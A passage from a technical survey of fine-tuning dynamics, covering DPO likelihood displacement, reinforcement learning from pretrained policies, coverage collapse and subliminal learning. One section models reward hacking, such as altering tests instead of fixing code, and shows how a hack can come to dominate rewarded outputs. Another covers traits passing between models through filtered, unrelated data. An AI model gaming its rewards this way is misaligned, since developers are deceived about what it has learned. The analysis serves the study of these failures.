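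The fixed-feature model therefore reproduces the main qualitative facts: the loss falls while the preferred response loses probability, the risk of this is greatest when the paired responses are similar, and a response with the opposite meaning can gain probability. To do so, it has to assume that responses share fixed features and that some other response lies further along the feature difference than the preferred one. It also treats each response as a single choice, so it leaves out the effect of a long response's hidden vectors.

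### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers a different explanation, based on the rejected response. The paper analyses a softmax model with a fixed hidden vector and trained output vectors, and considers only the half of the DPO gradient that lowers the rejected response's log-probability. For a single rejected token, this update adds to each token's score an amount proportional to its current probability, and also subtracts from the rejected token's score. The most likely token gains the most. The paper calls this the squeezing effect, and it is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely.

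For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.80 for the most likely token, 0.15 for the preferred token and 0.05 for the rejected token. A step of size 1 on the rejected half alone changes them to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The preferred token loses probability even though the step doesn't directly push it down.

The other half of the gradient undoes this. Raising the preferred token subtracts from each score the same amount that lowering the rejected token adds, so these terms cancel exactly for one prompt and one-token responses. With both halves, the probabilities become 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. Razin and colleagues therefore object that squeezing cannot by itself explain displacement, because the preferred token's probability never falls in Ren and Sutherland's own setting. The cancellation is not exact for longer responses, whose tokens follow different prefixes and so have different probabilities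 and hidden vectors. Squeezing may therefore contribute to displacement there, but the one-token model does not prove that it does.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments are consistent with such a contribution. They ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs with models of up to 2.8 billion weights and tracked several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these lost probability, which shifted to the sequence formed by choosing the model's most likely token at each position. That sequence's average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

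They also tested a remedy that follows from the theory. Before DPO, they trained the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model won 47% of comparisons against the standard model before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. In the three-response example, raising the rejected response's starting probability has the same benefit, because the preferred response gains probability as long as the rejected one is more likely than the third.

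### Imbalance, starting probabilities and curvature

Several later analyses develop the idea that the rejected half of the gradient is too strong. The simplest version compares the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, which are $-\beta\sigma(-m)/p(y^+)$ for the preferred response and $\beta\sigma(-m)/p(y^-)$ for the rejected one. The rejected derivative is larger in size by a factor of $p(y^+)/p(y^-)$, which is 20 at a margin of 3 in the table above. However, this imbalance depends on the choice of variable. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size, and gradient descent on the weights depends only on their combined effect through the features.

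*Rethinking DPO* (2025) includes a toy case in which DPO drives the chosen and rejected probabilities to zero together, and adding a supervised loss on the chosen response improves the behaviour. Razin and colleagues' theory explains why. With weight $\kappa$, the supervised loss adds the non-negative term $\kappa\lVert\nabla\log p(y^+)\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. In the three-response example, this term starts at $\kappa/9$.

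*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives how one DPO step changes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and finds that the change depends heavily on their initial values and on the geometry of the outputs. In vision-language models, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but the rejected part of the gradient is still large and noisy. Both accounts are consistent with Ren and Sutherland's advice to avoid rejected responses that the model would almost never produce.

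Removing the rejected half entirely could hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the two halves separately and finds that the rejected half has no clear effect on familiar inputs but influences behaviour on unfamiliar ones later in training. The paper suggests that this negative learning may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

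Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, give the most detailed account of squeezing. They use Ren and Sutherland's setting and represent the rejected response as a label trained with a negative learning rate. Let $g$ be the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, and let $e_k$ be its component along the $k$-th eigenvector of the loss's curvature in the scores, with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. One step multiplies this component by about

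$$1-\eta\,\lVert h\rVert^2\lambda_k.$$

This is the decay factor from linear regression. With a negative $\eta$ it exceeds one, so the error grows, and it grows fastest in the directions of highest curvature.

Luo and colleagues' remedy is sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a slightly perturbed copy of the weights and so adds a term in $\lambda_k^2$. The perturbation must have the same sign as the learning rate to reduce squeezing. In DPO runs on GPT-2 and on Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, the method raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability. Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon, but their theorem describes the two halves of the gradient separately, so it does not resolve Razin and colleagues' objection. The improvement in real models also does not show that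 the fixed-feature mechanism was responsible.

### Many pairs and a linearized network

The lazy approximation extends the fixed-feature model to a whole pretrained network. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) replaces $\delta$ with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights, computed before training. DPO then becomes logistic regression on these fixed vectors, one per preference pair.

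If some change in the weights orders every pair correctly, the loss has no minimum at finite weights. The weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin. The reweighted optimum is finite, but the reweighting argument assumes that the labels reflect how often people prefer each response, and most preference datasets record only one judgment per pair. In the three-response example, if 80% of judgments favoured $y^+$, training would stop at a margin of 1.39, where $y^+$ has a probability of 0.19. With a single judgment, the probability of $y^+$ goes to zero.

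Only the pairs with the smallest margin, the support pairs, determine the final direction. Sasaki and Sato prove that the number of support pairs is at most the largest eigenvalue of the kernel between pairs, divided by the square of the margin. They use this to explain why DPO changes only a few weights substantially. This explanation also relies on their assumption that each gradient difference is sparse, because the parts due to shared tokens should cancel. In models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, over 90% of the entries were near zero.

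The resulting bound on the number of changed weights is weak. If 10% of each difference vector's entries are nonzero, ten support pairs could change every weight. The concentration on a few pairs was also partial and slow. In GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of the pairs held about 11% of the total weight early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs.

The more useful result for alignment is that, in the linearized network, training on one set of pairs has a side effect on an unrelated pair: it changes that pair's margin by the inner product of the weight change and the pair's gradient difference. Sasaki and Sato compared training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness in GPT-2 and found that this side effect was 11 to 35 times smaller under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning. Displacement can still occur when the margin changes little, because both responses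 can lose probability together.

### Preferences that no reward can fit

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the log-odds of people's choices equal differences between rewards. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. Each choice has log-odds of about 1. The first two choices would then imply log-odds of about 2 for A over C, which means 88% of people would prefer A. No reward function fits all three choices exactly, even though they rank A, B and C consistently.

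*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, C over A). The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when a reward function exists, and here it is 1. The average of the squared sum, called the triangle-curl, limits how low the preference loss can go. A larger network can reduce the error due to limited capacity, but it can't lower this limit.

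*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO problem still has a unique solution for general preferences, but in general no closed formula like the reweighted optimum exists. The solution depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. If all three pairs in the example are equally common, DPO predicts preferences of about 66%, 66% and 80%. If the dataset hardly ever compares A with C, DPO predicts close to 73%, 73% and 88%.

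Wills and colleagues also bound how often a trained model agrees with people about which of two responses to make relatively more likely. Agreement falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess preference loss. They note that both responses may still lose probability. In the three-response example, agreement on the training pair is perfect after the first step, so this guarantee does not rule out displacement.

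### Models in which the features change

Among these theories, Razin and colleagues' model comes closest to feature learning, because its hidden vectors change during training. But each prompt has its own free hidden vector, not computed by a shared network, so training on one prompt can affect another only through the output vectors. For one-token responses, training on a second preference pair can lower the probability of the preferred response to the first prompt even if the two pairs do not conflict. For example, training one prompt to prefer "Sure" over "Never" lowers the probability of "No" on another prompt if the model gives "Sure" more probability than "Never" there and the two hidden vectors have a positive inner product. Such inner products were positive in every case that Razin and colleagues checked in one group of prompts.

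A search of papers from June 2025 on found no solvable model in which preference training changes the features a shared network computes, though one may exist. Without such a model, the theory cannot predict whether training on preference pairs about one kind of request will change how the network represents another kind.

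## Reinforcement learning from a pretrained policy

Preference pairs and weak labels specify particular responses, so training can act on a response even if the model would never have written it. In reinforcement learning, however, the model has to produce a response before a reward can reinforce it, as in the two-response example at the beginning. Most of the theory in this section derives the consequences of that dependence.

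### One rewarded response among many

Suppose a softmax model has a separate adjustable score for each of many possible responses to a prompt. One response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If $p$ is the probability of the right response, the expected reward is also $p$. Its derivative is $p(1-p)$ with respect to the right response's score and $-p\,p_j$ with respect to the score of wrong response $j$. Under gradient flow, $p$ grows at the squared length of this gradient:

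$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2\Big[(1-p)^2+\sum_j p_j^2\Big].$$

Supervised training on the right response follows the gradient of $\log p$, which points the same way but is $1/p$ times as long. The growth rate is therefore the same expression with $p$ in place of $p^2$. The sum over wrong responses is negligible if their probability is spread thinly, and it at most doubles the speed if a single wrong response has all of it. Leaving it out, we get $p^2(1-p)^2$ for the policy gradient and $p(1-p)^2$ for supervised training. Starting from $p_0$, the times to reach one half are

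$$t_{\text{reward}}=\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0},\qquad t_{\text{sup}}=2-\frac1{1-p_0}+\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

| Starting probability | Supervised training | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | 10,017 |

Training time grows with the logarithm of $1/p_0$ in supervised learning, but with $1/p_0$ itself in reinforcement learning. With rewards of 0 or 1, a correct sampled response produces the same policy gradient update as supervised training on that response, and an incorrect one produces no update. Reinforcement learning is therefore supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and its speed depends on how often the model samples them.

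### The base-model barrier

The example has one prompt. With many prompts, training on one can help with another, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study whether this help can make up for a low starting probability. Their softmax model writes a response of $N$ tokens, one at a time, from a vocabulary of $k$. It gives each candidate for the next token a score $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is a frozen feature vector of length at most one that depends on the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate. Every prompt has exactly one right response. Some unit vector $w^*$ scores each right token at least $\gamma$ higher than the alternatives, provided the earlier tokens are right.

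Their algorithm samples responses from a fixed policy and updates $w$ only on the rewarded ones. In the analysis, $w$ starts at zero, so pretraining matters only through the responses that the base model samples. Take the prompts on which the sampling policy gives the right response with probability at least $\alpha$, and let $\pi_\alpha$ be their share of all prompts. After $T$ samples, the average error on these prompts is at most of order

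$$\frac{1}{\pi_\alpha\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The cost is again proportional to $1/\alpha$, as in the example with one prompt.

To bound the error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the base model's probability of a correct response on the prompt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from hardest to easiest. If half the samples come from the base model and half are drawn uniformly, training reaches error $\varepsilon$ after about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon\,Q(\varepsilon))$ samples, or $k^N/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ if that is smaller. If the base model is right with probability 10% on nine prompts in ten and $10^{-12}$ on the rest, then $Q(0.2)=0.1$ and $Q(0.05)=10^{-12}$. Reaching 20% error takes about $50/\gamma^2$ samples, and reaching 5% takes about $2\times10^{13}/\gamma^2$.

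Trying several responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed but not the exponential number of reward checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, for suitable features and base models, any algorithm that uses only rewards for whole responses needs at least about $1/(\gamma^2Q(\varepsilon))$ checks. Better pretraining could lower this bound by raising $Q(\varepsilon)$, but with fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, there are tasks on which every pretraining method leaves $Q(\varepsilon)$ no better than uniform guessing. With many more examples than that, supervised training alone reaches error $\varepsilon$.

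These results are for the worst case, in which learning the answer to one prompt does not help the model answer the others. This happens, for example, when about $1/\gamma^2$ prompts have perpendicular features, so the model has to search for each answer separately. The barrier may be much lower when prompts share features.

Process rewards, which check each partial response, avoid the exponential search. At each position, the model can try tokens until one passes the check, then keep it and move on. This takes about $Nk$ checks in the worst case instead of $k^N$. With $N = 20$ tokens and a vocabulary of $k = 10$, that is 200 checks instead of $10^{20}$. The checker must determine whether a partial response matches the only right answer, so in effect it reveals the label one token at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that the checker is accurate and leave open how to learn one efficiently.

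They tested the theory on a synthetic task with 128-token responses and 32 clusters of prompts. After pretraining, the correct response had a probability below $10^{-12}$ in four of the clusters. Four thousand steps of training with whole-response rewards left these four at about zero, while many clusters that started with higher probabilities improved. Process rewards raised the average on the four.

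The test on a language model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B. Post-training raised the quantile for easier problems, but the quantile for the hardest ones was zero in both models. With 64 samples, a success rate of 0.1% usually looks the same as zero. The comparison also covers all of Qwen's post-training, not just reinforcement learning.

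### Long problems and the implicit curriculum

A solution with many steps has a low starting probability because every step has to be right. Patel and co-workers solved a model of this in 2023, the RL perceptron. A linear classifier with weights $w$ makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions on random inputs, and it earns a reward only if all of them agree with a target classifier. It learns by moving its weights towards the decisions it made in rewarded episodes. In high dimension, a small set of differential equations describes the average course of learning. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between $w$ and the target weights, and $P=1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ the chance that one decision is right. If the steps are small enough for sampling noise to be negligible, the equations reduce to

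$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}\propto\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,P^{\,T-1}}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The factor $P^{T-1}$ is the chance that the other decisions are also right. From random weights, $P=1/2$, so learning from ten-decision episodes starts 512 times more slowly than learning from single decisions. Starting from a pretrained policy with $\rho=0.9$ raises the factor from about 0.002 to 0.25. Patel and co-workers also found that a lenient reward speeds up early learning but leads to a less accurate classifier. They saw a similar trade-off in experiments on two video games.

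*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems of several lengths at once. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order, and the reward depends only on the final state. One layer is frozen and already applies a single operation correctly. The attention layer has to learn which operation in the prompt comes next.

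Attention starts uniform over the prompt. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that the policy gradient learns problems up to length $C_B$, a constant that measures how strongly the frozen layer responds to its inputs. For lengths above $2C_B$, the starting reward is about $1/d$, chance level for $d$ possible states, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length. Supervised training that shows the model the correct state after every step does not have this limit and learns much longer problems, but it also gives the model more information, as process rewards do.

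Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability $s$, and training adjusts the log-odds $u$ of $s$. A problem of length $L$ succeeds with probability $s^L$, and the derivative with respect to $u$, divided by the length, is

$$s^L(1-s).$$

Huang, Wen and colleagues prove nearly the same law for their transformer, but with $s$ replaced by the gap between the probability of the correct next state and that of an unrelated state.

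| Success per step | Length 5 | Length 15 | Length 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | $1.4\times10^{-14}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |

The entries are gradient sizes. When the success rate per step is 0.5, the model learns only from the short problems. This raises the success rate per step, which gives the longer problems a usable gradient. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum because no schedule imposes it.

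The gaps between lengths matter because a longer prompt contains more operations that compete for attention. If the right operation's attention score exceeds the others by $q$, it receives a share $e^q/(e^q+L-1)$ of the attention on a problem of length $L$. When that share reaches one half on problems of length 15, it is 78% on problems of length 5. If the next length after 5 is 35 instead, the share on problems of length 5 is 89% when it reaches one half on the longer ones, so the policy has less left to learn from the short problems.

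The theorems describe the time between near-perfect accuracy (99%) at one length and noticeable accuracy (1%) at the next. If the ratio $R$ between successive lengths grows without limit as $d$ does, this time scales as $d^{\,C_B-1}$. If $R$ is constant, the exponent is at most $C_B\big(1-\frac{C_B}{C_B+R}\big)-1$. For example, with $C_B=5$ and $R=3$, the exponent falls from 4 to at most about 0.9. In both cases, the model masters a new length quickly once it starts to make progress on it, so wide gaps between lengths produce a long plateau followed by a jump, while narrow gaps produce steady progress.

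In a synthetic test with 96 states, a model trained only on problems of length 5 learned them, while models trained only on length 15 or 45 stayed on a plateau. Training on all three lengths together shortened the plateaus. When a model was trained on lengths 5 and 35, its reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

Huang, Wen and colleagues then trained language models to multiply two $N$-digit numbers, with a reward only for the exact answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three or four digits, but its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps on five digits. When they trained on every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the shorter lengths first and reached a nontrivial accuracy on the longest. When they left wide gaps between lengths, training on three, six and nine digits for example, accuracy on the longest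 stayed at zero. The theory predicts a delay followed by a jump, so a run that ends before the jump cannot show whether more training would have worked. For the larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the wide-gap mixture also included harder problems (up to 18 digits instead of 10), which could explain part of the difference between the two mixtures.

The curriculum and the barrier are compatible because they rest on opposite assumptions about transfer. In the transformer model, short and long problems use the same skill, so success on one raises the chance of success on the other. This matters for safety testing because reinforcement learning may still teach a model a harmful strategy that the base model almost never produces, if easier versions of it earn rewards first.

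### Coverage collapse

Even if the base model has a high probability of producing a correct answer, learning may be slow when rewards take more than two values. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, whose bounds in the earlier sections depend on that probability, prove in the same work that ordinary policy gradients can violate any such bound.

An example with three kinds of response shows the mechanism. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A decent response has a reward of 0.9 and a starting probability of 1/2. A very large number of responses with zero reward share the remaining 1/3. Under the policy gradient, the score of response $y$ grows at the rate $p_y(r_y-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, initially 0.617. The decent response's score initially grows at a rate of 0.142 and the best response's at 0.064. The average reward rises, but the best response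 loses probability.

This model has an exact solution. Let $a$, $b$ and $B$ be the unnormalized softmax weights of the best response, the decent response and all the worthless ones together, and let $\delta$ be the reward gap between the best and the decent response. $B$ barely changes, because each worthless response is too unlikely for its score to move much. Dividing the growth equation for $b$ by the one for $a$ and integrating shows that

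$$\delta\ln(ab)-\frac Bb+\frac{(1-\delta)B}{a}$$

stays constant during training. This gives the lowest probability that the best response reaches, and a further integral gives the time until it reaches one half.

| Reward gap | Lowest probability of the best response | Time to reach 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | about 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | about 7,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000002 | more than 500 million |

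Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the lowest probability about 100,000 times smaller. For most of this time, the reward curve is almost flat just below the decent response's reward, so a developer could easily conclude that training had finished.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen on problems with one prompt, even when the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there, the policy gradient needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The theorem uses exact gradients and a separate score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared features cause the effect, which the paper calls coverage collapse. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws several responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, needs only a few draws on the same problems.

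With a single prompt and 0–1 rewards, coverage collapse is impossible because the expected reward equals the probability of a right answer. Collapse is possible with graded rewards, such as those from a model of human judgments. When many prompts share features, an update that raises the average reward could still lower the chance of success on some prompts.

A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse. The model can come close to the best reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the best response has become extremely unlikely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset its reference to the current model. If training solves the penalized problem exactly each time, each round multiplies the current model's probabilities by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and renormalizes them, as in the derivation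 of DPO. A smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. After $t$ rounds the probabilities are proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$, so the best response never loses probability. In the example with a gap of 0.1, its probability reaches one half when $t\eta\approx11$.

They prove that approximate solutions are good enough. If each is sufficiently accurate, every intermediate policy produces a best response at least half as often as the base model did on most prompts. For softmax models on frozen features, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO (two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms) then need a number of steps that grows only as $1/\varepsilon^3$ times the average number of tries the base model needs to find a best response. In this theory, clipping, which caps how much any one sample can affect an update, limits how many samples the algorithm needs but does not by itself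 prevent the collapse.

The analysis treats a whole response as one choice and assumes the reward is a linear function of the frozen features. Its only test is a simulation with exact gradients on a variant of the problem in the theorem, so the result does not show that language models lose coverage in practice. Some developers of reasoning models already reset the reference, which fits the theory. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps between resets, fewer than the theory suggests.

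### Rising confidence and what changes inside the model

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) looks for an explanation in the neural tangent kernel, which it splits into a readout part and a lower-layer part, following Tomihari and Sato.

Suppose the model samples token $y$ in context $c$ and the response earns a positive reward. Through the readout part of the kernel, the scores in another context $c'$ change by a vector proportional to

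$$\big(\phi(c')\cdot\phi(c)\big)\,\big(e_y-p(\cdot\mid c)\big),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The only positive entry in the second bracket is the one for $y$. If the inner product is positive, $y$ therefore gains more than any other token in every context, even unrelated ones. The sampled tokens are mostly those the model already preferred, so Tomihari argues that the updates tend to increase its confidence.

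The inner products seem to be positive. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors of different inputs was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, with minimums of 0.25 and 0.04. If two feature vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, an update in one context moves the token scores in the other by 60% as much. So for most pairs of contexts, this part of the kernel cannot confine an update to its own context.

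The argument describes one rewarded sample, and averaging over samples weakens it. If every response earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, because a frequently sampled token gets a small push each time and a rare one gets a large push. Confidence can still rise because rewards differ, or because a small batch pushes the model toward whatever it happened to sample. Many algorithms also subtract an average reward, so about half of the updates make the sampled tokens less likely. Reward training would increase confidence even if the argument were wrong, because without a penalty, the policy that maximizes the reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Tomihari reports that the output distribution became more concentrated during training, but this is consistent with each of these explanations.

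Tomihari also measured how fast different parts of a 32-layer model moved towards their final weights. The output layer approached its final weights earliest. Each part's movement was measured relative to its own total, so the results don't show which part changed most. They suggested training the output layer alone before the rest, as Kumar and colleagues proposed for supervised fine-tuning. Tomihari reports that training in this order speeds up reinforcement learning, though by a different mechanism than in supervised training.

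Changes in the weights are also poor evidence about changes in the features. In the model of Huang, Wen and colleagues, one can measure the internal change directly because the attention layer's function is known. Training on problems of length 5 made attention select the right operation at nearly every step, while training only on longer problems left it less accurate. The models of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu and of Huang, Jiang and colleagues assume frozen features, so they exclude such a change. Their predictions should be most reliable when a model's hidden representations differ little before and after training. Even then, small changes in many features could add up to a large change in behaviour.

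### What the solvable models imply about reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as changing the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. The theorems above define the right or best response by its reward, so they apply to hacks as well as to honest solutions. An algorithm that keeps the best-rewarded response within reach also keeps a hack within reach if the hack scores highest. In the example with a gap of 0.1, suppose the hack has a reward of 1 and the honest answer has a reward of 0.9. Ordinary policy gradients then take about 7,900 units of time to reach a hacking rate of one half, while reference resets avoid the plateau that causes this delay.

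Often the hack and the honest solution earn the same reward. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the softmax weights of the honest solution and the hack, both with reward 1, among a very large number of wrong responses. The policy gradient then gives

$$\frac{da}{a^2}=\frac{db}{b^2},$$

so $1/a-1/b$ stays constant. Suppose the honest solution starts at a probability of 0.02 and the hack at 0.01. By the time the model earns a reward half the time, the hack accounts for only 2% of the rewarded responses, down from a third. If we swap the starting probabilities, the hack accounts for 98%. The policy gradient amplifies whichever rewarded response has the early lead. Exact solutions with reference resets preserve the original ratio of two to one, so the hack would continue to account for a third of the rewarded responses.

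This changes if one trick works on many prompts. Suppose there are $M$ prompts, each with its own honest solution and its own score for it, while a single shared score controls the hack everywhere. The hack's score then receives the gradient from all the prompts, and each honest solution receives only its own. The constant becomes $M/a-1/b$, and the hack wins whenever

$$M\,b_0>a_0,$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting weights. With 100 prompts, a hack that starts at 0.001 overtakes honest solutions that start at 0.02. When the model earns a reward half the time, about 97% of its rewarded responses are hacks. Honest problem-solving also draws on shared skills, so real cases should lie between these two extremes.

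The reward measured by an imperfect reward model differs from the true reward by an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed across the base model's responses, with variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then reweighting the base model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the measured reward, raises the average true reward by $\sigma_g^2/\beta$ and the average measured reward by $(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)/\beta$. When the variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real, however small $\beta$ is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a worse result in language models, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward. As training against a smaller reward model continued, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The Gaussian model cannot reproduce this fall, which requires the error to behave differently among the responses with the highest measured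 reward, where hacks would be.

These calculations all take the hack's starting probability as given, but a low probability is hard to measure. If a hack has a probability of 0.0001, a developer who samples 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The theory of the implicit curriculum suggests that such a hack may become more common if milder versions earn rewards, but its theorem covers only a single skill applied to problems of different lengths. A solvable model of reward hacking would need at least two skills, one honest and one not, with features shaped by pretraining. It would also have to let reinforcement learning change those features, because the number of prompts on which a trick works depends on whether the policy represents them as the same kind of situation.

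## Subliminal learning: a one-step theorem tested on language models

A model can acquire a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on another model's output that is unrelated to cats. Cloud and co-authors reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. It matters for alignment because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and filtering that text for bad content may not stop the new model from picking up bad behaviour. Cloud and co-authors also proved a theorem about the effect, but it covers only a single small training step.

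### The effect and its controls

In the standard experiment, the experimenters give a teacher model an instruction saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. The teacher is as capable as the student, unlike in weak-to-strong training.

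*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion weights, and collected 2,000 answers per condition. The student of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The control shows that training on number lists does not by itself create the preference.

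Cloud and co-authors also found a version of subliminal learning in small image classifiers. The network has one output for each digit and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. In Li and colleagues' replication, the student then classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, though it had never trained on one. A student that started from different random weights got 9.5%, about chance.

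### The theorem

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share, and let $\Delta_T$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. The student imitates the teacher on some set of inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. In the linear approximation used for kernel regression, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. One gradient descent step on half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

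$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

The inner product of the two weight changes is therefore a squared norm:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge0.$$

Now suppose the teacher's change was itself one gradient step on a loss $L_T$, so that $\Delta_T=-\eta_T\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student's step changes that loss by approximately

$$\nabla L_T\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2.$$

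To first order, imitation therefore never raises the teacher's loss, and it lowers the loss unless the teacher's change leaves the imitated outputs the same. The inputs affect this result only through $J$, so they can be noise or lists of numbers.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Let the trait depend only on the first weight, and let the teacher's change be $(1,0)$. On one noise input, the output has gradient $(0.2,1)$, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. The student's step is $\eta\,(0.04,0.2)$, which mostly changes the second weight but also moves the first in the right direction. A second noise input with gradient $(0.2,-1)$ adds another $0.04\eta$ to the first weight and cancels the change in the second. If the student trains to zero error on the first input alone, it acquires about 4% of the teacher's trait. If it trains to zero error on both, it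 acquires the whole trait. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their student's digit accuracy rose steeply as they increased the number of extra outputs it imitated from one to ten.

Language models learn from sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs, but the argument still holds on average. If $g$ is the gradient of a token's log-probability, the expected inner product for a small teacher change is $\eta$ times the average of $(g\cdot\Delta_T)^2$, which cannot be negative. The signal in real data is uneven. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the total difference that the teacher's bias made to the token probabilities.

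### Many steps, other optimizers and prompted teachers

The guaranteed fall in the teacher's loss is proportional to $\eta_T$, while the error from curvature grows with $\eta_T^2$, so a fall is no longer guaranteed once the teacher has moved far enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, observed this in a small digit classifier and in simulated quantum networks. The student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher moved farther.

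The theorem also doesn't cover later student steps, which start from weights the two models no longer share. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied these steps in the digit experiment with 100 random seeds. The gradient for imitating the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. The students averaged 55% accuracy. Removing the component of each update that would lower the digit loss reduced accuracy to 10%, although the students imitated the extra outputs just as well. A tiny but persistent alignment therefore accounts for the effect in this network.

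Sharing weights may not produce a noticeable effect. In another test, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In two small convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow fully connected network, the student reached 41% of the teacher's confusion rate. One possible reason for a weak effect is that the squared norm in the theorem can be close to zero. Another is that after many steps the teacher's total change is no longer proportional to the gradient of any one loss, so the student may move towards the teacher without acquiring the trait.

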